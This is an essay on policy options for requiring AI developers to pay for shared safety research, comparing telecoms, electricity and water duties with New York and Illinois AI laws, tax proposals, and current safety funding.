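# Requiring AI developers to fund safety public goods: lessons from telecoms, electricity and water

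## Why safety work is underfunded, and three ways the law makes companies pay

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it mostly benefits one company and its customers, as when a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains its own chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Other safety work helps everyone who builds AI or is affected by it. Examples include evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) that any laboratory can run, public datasets of harmful requests, and interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A legislature that wants more of this shared work could require AI developers to pay for it or do it themselves. Telephone, electricity and water companies have had comparable duties for decades, and their record shows which duties regulators managed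 to enforce and which ones companies gamed.

### The public-good problem

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it does not reduce anyone else's and the supplier cannot keep out people who have not paid. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the first property to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave in 1959, and gives national defence as the standard case. An openly published evaluation method is also a public good, because any number of laboratories can use it and its inventor cannot charge those that learn it from the paper. A safety public good is safety work whose benefits reach all developers and the public whether or not they paid for it.

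If a developer keeps a safety method secret, outsiders get nothing from it, and economists would call it a club good, like a film in a cinema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the line between public goods and club goods depends partly on law and technology. A patent, for example, can stop people from using an idea they could otherwise copy. So a law that made developers fund safety research without making them publish it could give each of them a private advantage.

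Developers underfund shared safety work because the one that pays gets only part of the benefit. Suppose there are four developers, and every dollar any of them spends on this work returns $0.40 to each of the four. The dollar returns $1.60 to the group, but the developer that spent it gets back only $0.40 and so loses $0.60. The table shows one developer's result, depending on how many of the other three spend a dollar.

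| Others that pay $1 | Result if this developer pays | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$0.60 | $0.00 |
| 1 | −$0.20 | $0.40 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 3 | $0.60 | $1.20 |

In every row, paying leaves the developer $0.60 worse off than not paying. All four can work this out, so none of them pays and each ends up with nothing, although each would have gained $0.60 if all had paid. More generally, with *n* developers and a return of *r* dollars to each, the group gains from the spending when *n* × *r* is above 1, while a developer acting alone gains only when *r* itself is above 1. Among four developers, any project that returns between $0.25 and $1 to each is worth doing and goes unfunded. (The $0.40 is an illustration, not a measurement.)

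People facing this same choice contribute somewhat more than the theory predicts, at least at first. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, put participants in groups of four, gave each of them 20 points a round, multiplied whatever they contributed by 1.6 and split the result equally, so that each point returned 0.4 to every member. In the laboratory, average contributions fell from 11.04 points in the first round to 4.63 in the tenth. The experimenters then let members give up one point to take three from another member. Contributions jumped to 12.94 in the next round and averaged 16.26 over the following ten. The stage with penalties always came second, so the fresh start may explain part of the jump, and students playing for about $20 may behave differently from corporations. Still, contributions in this experiment held up only when members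 could penalise one another.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to wait for others to act. The shortfall is probably worst for exploratory research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such research has large upfront costs and that its findings also benefit others, which is the usual argument for public research grants.

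A reasonable objection is that only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that when a group is small and the good is important, contributing may serve a member's own interest. A developer large enough to get back $1.10 for each dollar it spent would pay for the work by itself, and the others would benefit too. That is one reason to expect some published safety research without any law, but it doesn't apply to projects where even the largest developer would get back less than a dollar for each dollar spent.

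An agreement among the developers would not fully solve the problem either, because many of the people whom AI could harm are neither developers nor customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the harm to victims does not appear in the company's accounts. Suppose instead that a dollar of safety work returns $0.20 to each of the four developers and also spares the public $2 of harm. That dollar does $2.80 of good, but the developers would turn the project down even if they cooperated perfectly, because they would count only their own $0.80.

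Markets reward some safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies running chatbots. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full value of its safety work. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks, for which the market's reward is probably even weaker.

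Nobody can say with much precision how large the shortfall is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, drew on a rough staffing estimate and likened the investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Both measures are crude, because publication counts miss research that companies keep in-house and job titles don't show whether the work helps anyone outside the company. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, though the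 figure covers every way of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, of which shared research is only one.

### Prohibitions, duties of care and positive duties

John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses out of personal interest unless the state repaid them from a compulsory levy (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most rules for companies require much less than such a levy.

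A prohibition forbids conduct. American railroads once charged favoured shippers such as Standard Oil less than other customers, and state courts repeatedly ruled that they could not do so. A company can usually comply by refraining from the forbidden conduct, so a prohibition alone pays for little research.

A duty of care requires a company to take precautions with its own product. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55(1) of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to identify, assess and mitigate the risks from those models throughout their life. This can require a great deal of safety work, but a developer can do it with in-house methods that competitors never see, so the work may add nothing to shared knowledge.

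A positive duty requires a company to supply something for others, as in the classic case of a utility's duty to serve. Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025), in *Utilities’ Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification*, trace this duty to English common law on mills and ferries. These businesses needed so much capital that a second operator made no sense, so the law allowed a monopoly and in return required its holder to serve anyone who asked. Today the duty requires American electric utilities to connect new customers in their territory, give them adequate service and keep that service going. It covers only reasonable requests, but it applies even when a connection loses money. In 1917 the US Supreme Court held that such companies "may not pick and choose" the profitable parts of their territory.

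Similar proposals exist for AI. *Position* (2025) argues that the law should require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their large models, so that outside researchers can develop safety tools on them. It estimates that the cost to a laboratory would be low, about one extra training run to distil the large model into a small one. The laboratory would have to supply something to people who are not its customers, which neither a prohibition nor a duty of care would require.

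However, one half of the utility bargain is missing for AI. The electric company got an exclusive territory in exchange for its obligations, whereas AI developers compete with one another and no government has promised them captive customers to cover the cost.

### Three forms the duty takes

Utility law imposes the positive duty in three main ways, which differ in who does the work and how visible the cost is.

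Under a universal service obligation, the company itself must serve customers or places that it would not serve for profit, at a regulated price and quality. British broadband is an example. Under the rules in Ofcom's *Your right to request a decent broadband service*, a household without a connection of 10 megabits per second, and with no public scheme due to provide one within a year, can request one from BT (or KCOM, in Hull). The company has 30 days to confirm whether the household qualifies and what the connection will cost. If the household's share of the building work comes to £3,400 or less, the household pays nothing towards construction. Above that, Ofcom obliges BT to build only if the customer pays the excess. ISPreview's *Biannual April 2026 Progress Update on BTs 10Mbps UK Broadband USO* (2026) put the number of premises connected at 9,089, up from 8,553 six months earlier.

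In a cross-subsidy, a company charges some customers above cost so that it can serve others, or run another activity, below cost. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) gives an example from the old American telephone system. A New York City brokerage firm that made heavy use of long-distance calls paid more than those calls cost. The surplus, which was not listed separately on the firm's bill, held down the price of local service for homeowners in Fishkill, a small town up the Hudson.

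A levy is a compulsory payment by companies in one industry, reserved for a stated purpose. American telephone carriers pay a percentage of their revenue, reset each quarter, into the Universal Service Fund, and a separate body distributes the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (2026), the fund has paid out about $8 billion a year since 1998. In 2024 it paid out $8.6 billion, including $4.5 billion for networks in areas that are expensive to reach and $2.6 billion for schools and libraries.

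Each arrangement has a possible AI counterpart. The law could require a developer to produce a set amount of published safety research with its own staff. A regulator could let a developer build the cost of such research into its prices. Or developers could pay into a fund that commissions the research from universities and independent laboratories. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones floated a version of this third option, a tax on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

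### How American telephone policy moved to an explicit fund

The United States has tried all three arrangements in telephone service, and its experience explains why legislators came to prefer a visible payment. In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress told the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make telephone service available to all Americans at reasonable charges. Without regulation, carriers had good reason to neglect some customers. As the Supreme Court recounts, a network's fixed costs are spread over many more users in a city than in the countryside, and businesses will pay more than households or schools for the same service.

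For decades, US telephone subsidies were mostly built into prices. Carriers were regulated monopolies, and the FCC and state commissions set their rates so that long-distance callers subsidised local ones, businesses subsidised households, and urban customers subsidised rural ones. In the 1980s, the FCC added some explicit subsidies. It began charging long-distance carriers and passing the proceeds to phone companies in high-cost areas, and it began cutting low-income customers' phone bills directly through a programme called Lifeline.

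Congress replaced the hidden part of the subsidy in 1996, in a law meant to open telecommunications to competition. A regulator can hold the brokerage firm's rate above cost only while the firm has no other carrier to choose. Once a rival can offer the firm a cheaper call, the surplus that paid for Fishkill disappears. The new law required every interstate carrier to contribute to a fund, named the kinds of people and institutions the money was for, and left the FCC to run the programmes. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in June 2025.

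The competitive half of this history is the part relevant to AI. A developer that pays for published safety research out of its product revenue is running something like the old cross-subsidy, except that no regulator sets the amount and no rule stops a rival from undercutting it. An explicit payment that falls on all developers alike removes that disadvantage. It also lets legislators look up the total and debate it.

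### No subscriber to complain

The comparison with utilities has one serious weakness. Universal service provides a known service to identifiable people. Before the FCC subsidises a service, the 1996 law requires it to consider whether the service is essential to education, public health or public safety, and whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. Public money therefore arrives after millions of people have bought the service and its use is well understood. An interpretability project could not meet the subscription test, because it has no subscribers.

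The people whom safety research might protect don't know when it goes undone, and this mainly makes enforcement harder. By contrast, if BT fails to build a connection, a household at a known address lacks broadband and can report it. California's electric utilities have fallen years behind in connecting charging stations for electric vehicles, and the state's regulator knows this partly because the stations' operators filed complaints. Governments also struggle to judge how much of any public good people want, because nobody's purchases reveal it.

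The results of safety work are also uncertain. It is easy to check whether a telephone line to a farmhouse carries calls, but when a safety project fails, an outsider can't easily tell whether the problem was hard or the developer gave it to its weakest team. The value of the whole effort is uncertain as well. Gilson reports that in about a third of the 10 million simulations Jones ran, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk was zero, because the danger was negligible or the spending would not have worked. Instead of judging results, a regulator could count the dollars or computing power spent on safety. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, warns that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, which leaves a developer room to relabel work it was going to do anyway.

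The duty to serve is therefore a better guide to placing a burden on companies by law than to checking what the public got for it. The research levies in electricity, gas and water are a closer guide to checking results, because customers there also pay for work that none of them ordered and whose results nobody can promise.

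## What AI developers are already required or asked to pay for

From 1 January 2027, New York State will charge the largest AI developers a fee to help pay for its supervision of them. Illinois will begin charging a similar fee on the same day, and from 2028 it will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither law sets money aside for research. A few academics and advocates have proposed ways to get more shared safety research from the industry. US senators have also proposed taxing AI companies, though mainly to help workers and spread the profits.

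### New York's charge for supervision

The charge is part of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended, with the legislature's agreement, in March 2026. It applies to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a lab that belongs to a large technology group has to pay even if it sells almost nothing itself.

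Section 1428 of the Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement must give the company's names, addresses and contacts, and a privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model has a new owner.

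DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the system. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office is still small. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time employee would be a former head of compliance at an AI security company.

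The developers' money covers the cost of administering the law, which means staff to register companies, review incident reports and receive the quarterly summaries of risk from models that developers use internally. The department could not spend it on, for example, an interpretability grant to a university. From 2028 the office must also write an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents across the industry. This by-product comes close to a safety public good, because each developer can learn from accidents at the others if the state publishes the report. The first reports may contain little, because most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

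The department must divide the cost "pro rata", or proportionally, but section 1428 has no formula and does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. The choice could matter a good deal. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and only two developers register, one with $1 billion in revenue and the other with $9 billion. Equal shares would cost each of them $5 million, while shares based on revenue would cost them $1 million and $9 million. Shares based on computing power would give a third split.

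The department can settle the question by regulation, though it does not appear to have done so yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to write rules, and that California's otherwise similar law gives the responsible agency no such power. New York's treatment of cryptocurrency is a partial precedent. In 2022 the department proposed charging the crypto companies it licenses for their own supervision. According to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*, the department gave no amounts, and the fees would depend on its total spending on oversight. A company that had not paid after 30 days could lose its licence.

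AI developers that don't pay face a milder penalty. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure or to correct false information in it. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue takes in within seven hours. The daily fine does not apply to late payment. For that, the office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", and Davis Wright Tremaine reads this as recovery of the unpaid sum. If that is right, a company that ignores its bill eventually owes little more than the bill. (The wording could also mean a second payment of the same size, which would be a real deterrent.)

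The state's attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but these cover missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of a developer's own safety framework, not non-payment. The state would have to rely on the rule that a developer may not operate without paying, and it seems unlikely that officials would shut down a widely used model over an overdue invoice.

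### Illinois and the duty to buy an audit

Illinois charges developers for supervision in nearly the same way. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of the cost that the state's emergency management agency expects for the year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. This statute has no formula for the shares either.

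The Illinois Act requires large frontier developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the Act that obliges it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and report on each new model. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls.

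To keep the auditor independent, the legislature barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit risks the same penalties as in New York, up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

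This is a small example of a delivery duty, meaning a duty to carry out or procure a set amount of work instead of paying into a fund. The developer chooses the supplier and pays it directly, so the state doesn't need a fund administrator or a price forecast. But the statute sets no minimum hours or budget. Two audits could both meet its standards on paper and differ several times over in cost and depth, and a developer has a clear reason to prefer the cheaper one. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, skipping it could be cheaper in the first year.

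Most of what the developer pays for is information about itself. An auditor who finds that a company follows its own framework tells the public something useful about that company, but does not improve anyone's ability to test a model for dangerous behaviour. Audits do have some wider benefits. The report must describe the methods used, so other auditors can copy them unless the developer redacts that part, and steady demand should help specialist firms grow. A legislature that wanted to increase these benefits could require auditors to publish their test methods in full.

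Other existing and proposed duties on developers also mostly concern their own products. One is the European rule on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Another is in a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the US Congress in July 2026, which Spangler reports would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut down a system. Building this ability could be expensive, and the company that paid for the engineering might never share it.

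### Proposals that would pay for research

In October 2023, a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. People still cite the figure, but the commitment was voluntary, and the proposal included no way to collect the money or check how companies spent it. Later proposals call for smaller amounts and describe the funding mechanism in more detail.

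The gentlest proposal is a tax credit. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the federal government refund 25% of what a company spends on qualifying safety and security research. To receive the credit, a company must spend more than it did the previous year, publish its findings apart from sensitive details, and keep an up-to-date public policy on how it will manage risk as its models grow more capable. The credit would expire after ten years.

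The publication condition is the best part of the design, because a developer that kept its methods secret would get no credit. But the rate looks too low to change much. In the earlier four-developer example, a company lost $0.60 on each dollar of shared research. A 25% credit cuts that loss to $0.35, so the company still declines. A credit of this size changes the decision only for projects that return between $0.75 and $1 to the developer for each dollar spent.

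The previous-year baseline is meant to ensure additionality, so that the policy rewards only work that would not have happened without it. ARI's wording allows two readings, and both have problems. If exceeding the baseline qualifies all of a company's spending, a developer that goes from $100 million to $101 million receives $25.25 million for $1 million of extra work. If only the increase qualifies, a company that spends a steady $100 million a year receives nothing, while one that alternates between $50 million and $150 million spends the same on average and receives $25 million every second year. A fixed baseline of $100 million would halve the reward for alternating but not remove it.

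The list of qualifying research is also broad. It includes data privacy, bias and human-AI collaboration, which companies already spend money on because their customers care about them. Companies could easily relabel ordinary product work as qualifying research, and the tax authorities would have to catch it.

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose combining tax credits with penalties. Their framework, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, would rebuild the existing research tax credits to reward basic and applied work on safety. It would also give customers a credit for buying safe AI products, impose rising tax penalties on developers that do not comply, and spend the revenue from those penalties on public research on AI safety. Only this last measure would make companies pay for research they don't control. The funding would be erratic because it would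 fall as developers' compliance improved, so a laboratory could not rely on it to hire people for a five-year project. Illinois puts its AI penalties into a fund that belongs to the attorney general, rather than into safety research.

A regular tax would provide steadier funding. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute gains and costs, and to fund oversight. Oversight includes standards, incident reporting systems, evaluation tools and the capacity to audit, several of which are safety public goods. They argue that no single company will fully fund infrastructure that all companies share.

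Their case rests partly on how little the federal government spends. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's request for 2027 was $73 million. Taxpayers provide this money and Congress sets the amount each year, so it can shrink whenever priorities change. As an alternative, Faivre and Cen point to the fees on tobacco companies that help pay for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate them. They also warn that revenue from an AI tax may go elsewhere unless the statute reserves it for oversight.

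A tax's design depends partly on its purpose. A tax meant to discourage an activity raises less money as the activity declines, whereas a research levy needs steady revenue. Faivre and Cen therefore argue that a tax for oversight need not match the harm each company causes, and that the rate should be as low as the purpose allows. One drawback of AI taxes they list is that companies may treat the charge as a fee and carry on as before. This is not a drawback for a research levy, which is meant to raise money.

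In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed that the government indemnify AI developers against catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover or any developer to compensate, and charge each developer a fee in return. The fee would depend on how risky the developer was, as determined by surveys of experts, and would help pay for safety research. A developer could lower its fee by becoming safer, which a flat levy would not allow. However, there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the fees, and the developers with the most to lose would contest estimates of their risk.

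Under the windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Signing it today costs a company almost nothing. Its timing is a serious flaw for funding safety research, because the money would arrive only after the company had built and sold the kind of system that the research was supposed to make safe.

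### AI taxes with other purposes

Several better-known proposals would raise far more money and spend it on other things. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology companies for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute gains from the ownership of AI. Faivre and Cen, who survey these plans, also discuss a tax on the use of AI services, such as a charge on each token (the small unit of text developers use to measure usage). Its main purpose would be to replace the payroll taxes that governments lose when companies use AI instead of employees.

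None of these would pay for interpretability research or shared evaluations unless Congress added them as permitted uses. They could still make a safety levy harder to pass, because a company that already pays a token tax and has handed over some of its stock will resist a further charge more strongly, and legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject. But once the government is collecting an AI tax, it could reserve a small percentage for research without a new collection system. Charges on AI companies' electricity, usage and revenue would fall on different firms, and the label "AI tax" doesn't specify how the money would be spent.

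### The case against compulsory charges

Opponents argue that charges slow innovation. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and the country's lead in AI. President Trump has warned that excessive regulation would help China. These remarks concern regulation in general, not research levies, but the same reasoning applies to levies. Faivre and Cen, who favour AI taxes, accept that higher costs could slow both the development and the use of AI.

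How much a levy would slow AI developers depends on its size relative to their revenue. If five developers had to cover the National Institute of Standards and Technology's $73 million request for 2027 in equal shares, each would pay $14.6 million. That is 0.07% of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year, too little to affect its plans. For a company just above New York's $500 million threshold, it is almost 3%, which might well mean fewer engineers or a smaller training run. The objection that a levy would slow innovation is therefore weak against a modest charge that rises with a company's size, and much stronger against equal shares, which New York's undefined "pro rata" does not rule out. Developers would also benefit from the levy, since they could all use the evaluations and methods it paid for.

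The second argument is that developers will move. Faivre and Cen take this seriously for taxes on data centres, because a company can train its models in another state or country with little inconvenience to its customers. Moving matters less when payment is a condition of access to a market. New York's Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas would still owe its share for as long as New Yorkers used its products. A levy would probably fail to collect from a foreign developer that puts its model online for anyone to download and has neither staff nor a bank account in the United States, and competitors that did pay would have a fair complaint.

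The industry's best argument may be that it already does safety work. In the findings that open the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act, the state's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. But it said that some gave the public too little information, and too inconsistently, so the law had to set a common standard. That reasoning justifies compulsory disclosure, but it doesn't show that companies do too little research.

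ARI cites a more relevant case, OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power to a new team working on the safety of highly capable AI. Less than a year later, OpenAI had disbanded the team and both its leaders had resigned, one writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". This is one team at one company, and OpenAI continued some safety work after the team closed. But the promise was unusually large and public, and outsiders had no way to enforce it. A levy or a delivery duty would at least give someone the right to demand the money or the work.

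A developer that already publishes a good deal of safety research could reasonably object that a flat levy would make it pay twice, once through its own staff and once through the fund. It might cut its voluntary research in response. The law could let companies deduct the cost of published research from what they owe, but the regulator would then have to decide which publications counted.

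## Deciding which safety work to fund, and how much

A law that makes developers pay for shared safety research must define that research precisely enough for officials to reject claims for work that doesn't qualify. Legislators would probably start with evaluations, interpretability and safety datasets. Each of these areas includes some work that helps everyone and some that mainly helps the company doing it, so a law that only named the areas would fund both.

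### Evaluations

An evaluation consists of a method (the tasks, the software that runs them and the scoring rules) and a run of that method on a particular model. A published method is a public good, while the run is mostly a cost of the company's own product, as a crash test is part of the cost of selling a car. In September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations asked the US Senate to make independent evaluations of advanced models compulsory (ARI, 2026). Such a law would get many runs funded, but the organisations did not ask for money to develop better tests.

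A legal definition could cover designing, checking, publishing and maintaining a method, including enough trial runs to show that it works on several companies' models. Each developer would then pay to test its own products. Maintenance belongs in the definition because open-source evaluation tools need active upkeep, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, and because a test is no longer very informative once every new model passes it. Officials could check whether two independent teams get the same score for the same model, and count how many developers and government institutes are using the method a year after its release.

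Suppliers of safety work already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a small AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that the fund picked from more than 100 proposals. For example, researchers at the University of Illinois are evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can use a computer, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

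### Interpretability

Published interpretability findings are a public good too, but the same research can improve the product. A tool that shows why a model makes a mistake also helps the model's owner fix the mistake and sell a better model. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement, and warn that it gives countries a reason to keep some safety tools to themselves.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and had become standard practice across the industry by 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field based on 323 documented events, counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. A safety fund set up in 2017 would have had good reason to pay for this work, but unless someone had revised its rules, the fund would have been subsidising ordinary product development by 2025.

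It would be better to define eligible work by whether outsiders receive the code, any trained components, and instructions complete enough to repeat the result on a model that anyone can download. Excluding everything that might improve a product would rule out too much. To measure a tool's usefulness, the regulator could give it to a team that did not build it, along with a model containing a planted fault, and see whether the team finds the fault. Counting papers would be easier but would reveal little about usefulness, since the annual number on the subject rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025 without anyone having to show that the tools worked.

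Universities, non-profits and start-ups such as Goodfire could all supply this research. The genealogy found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, against $268 million of venture investment in safety start-ups of all kinds. The grant figure is surely too low, because general grants to laboratories can also pay for interpretability. The venture figure suggests that investors expect some safety work to sell at a profit. A fund could pay these firms for tools they publish, but it shouldn't pay for the versions they keep private.

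### Safety datasets

Useful datasets can go unfunded for the same reason as other shared work. In AI safety, such datasets include collections of harmful requests, which developers use to train filters, and records of accidents. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) makes the same argument about medical data. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is supporting more than $125 million in grants for health data.

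Publishing a test dataset can ruin it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the published questions and answers, and a high score may reflect memory. Other datasets are dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, examiners need the correct answers, which are partial instructions for making one.

Requiring open publication would therefore exclude some of the most valuable datasets. The law could instead require free access on the same terms for every qualified laboratory and researcher, with an independent custodian deciding who qualifies. The data would strictly be a club good, but no developer would control who could use it. One of the health projects, OpenADMET, will run blinded competitions to test AI predictions about drugs. A custodian of safety data could similarly run hidden questions on a developer's model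 and return only the score. It could publish harmless questions once it had replaced them.

The regulator could check the error rate in the answers, how long outside researchers wait for access, and whether models score much better on old published questions than on new hidden ones. A large gap would suggest that the models had memorised the old questions. Government institutes are natural custodians, while universities and specialist organisations could write the questions.

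### Limits borrowed from telecoms law

A fund can keep growing even with good definitions, because researchers can always propose more work that fits them. American telecoms law addresses this by requiring each subsidised service to be essential, widely used and affordable. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a service must meet every one of these conditions. The dissent read them as factors the FCC could balance, so it might fund a little-used service that schools badly needed. That reading would weaken the limits, since almost any proposal is strong on one point.

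The affordability condition also protects the people who pay for the subsidy. As the Court noted, a large enough subsidy could make even a luxury service cheap for its recipients, but the contributions would raise prices for everyone else. The law also requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for its programmes, which the Court read to mean enough to fund them and no more.

These limits seem to have worked reasonably well. The Court found that carriers paid $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The dissent found that payouts had nearly doubled since 1998, but some programmes were only getting started that year. The FCC's own rules also cap some programmes, so the statute may not be the only reason growth was limited. The most likely route to expansion is through two clauses that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services, and the Court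 did not rule on those.

An AI fund could use similar conditions, again with each one mandatory:

| Telecoms condition | Possible condition for an AI fund |
|---|---|
| Essential to education, public health or public safety | The project addresses a severe harm named in the statute |
| Used by a substantial majority of households | It applies to several developers' models, and funding ends if nobody outside the project uses the results within three years |
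| Affordable | Congress caps the total and the size of any single grant |
| No equivalent | No developer would have paid for the work anyway |

The use condition has to rest on expected use because a new research method has no customers. This makes it weaker than the telephone version, since researchers can easily find a friendly laboratory to promise interest. The cut-off after three years therefore matters more than the promise. The last condition, additionality, would exclude techniques that had become routine, as human feedback did. The FCC has a comparable power to update the services it subsidises, provided they still meet the statutory conditions. The Court observed that without this power, a programme built around landlines would be obsolete by now.

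### What funders spend now

Most of the voluntary money comes from a few philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 and will probably more than double again in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 digest, also shows steep increases at smaller funders.

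The OpenAI Foundation is a new and potentially very large donor. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion on AI resilience and the life sciences. As well as model safety, "AI resilience" includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

AI companies' gifts to outside researchers are much smaller. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* put the programme's total at more than £27 million, with 60 grants in the first round. In November 2026, OpenAI promised another $2 million for research on children and AI, including shared tools for measuring risks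 (OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*).

| Funder or programme | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M; $351M; over $1B expected | 2024; 2025; 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M; about $177M | 2025; first half of 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | up to $100M | 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
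| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | over $130M | grants nearing completion in 2026 | Zaremba |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10M | total since late 2023 | Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | over £27M | programme total, early 2026 | Particle.news |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159M | recorded up to mid-2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | $74M | recorded up to mid-2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
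| Canadian government | $36.5M | recorded up to mid-2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| US National Science Foundation | $20M | recorded up to mid-2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |

Coefficient Giving's three figures are comparable because they come from one funder and cover the same kinds of work. They measure commitments rather than spending. A $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, for example, covers three years. The Longview and Macroscopic figures are roughly comparable with Coefficient Giving's. The three funders' 2026 figures add up to about $1.3 billion, but that total counts some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

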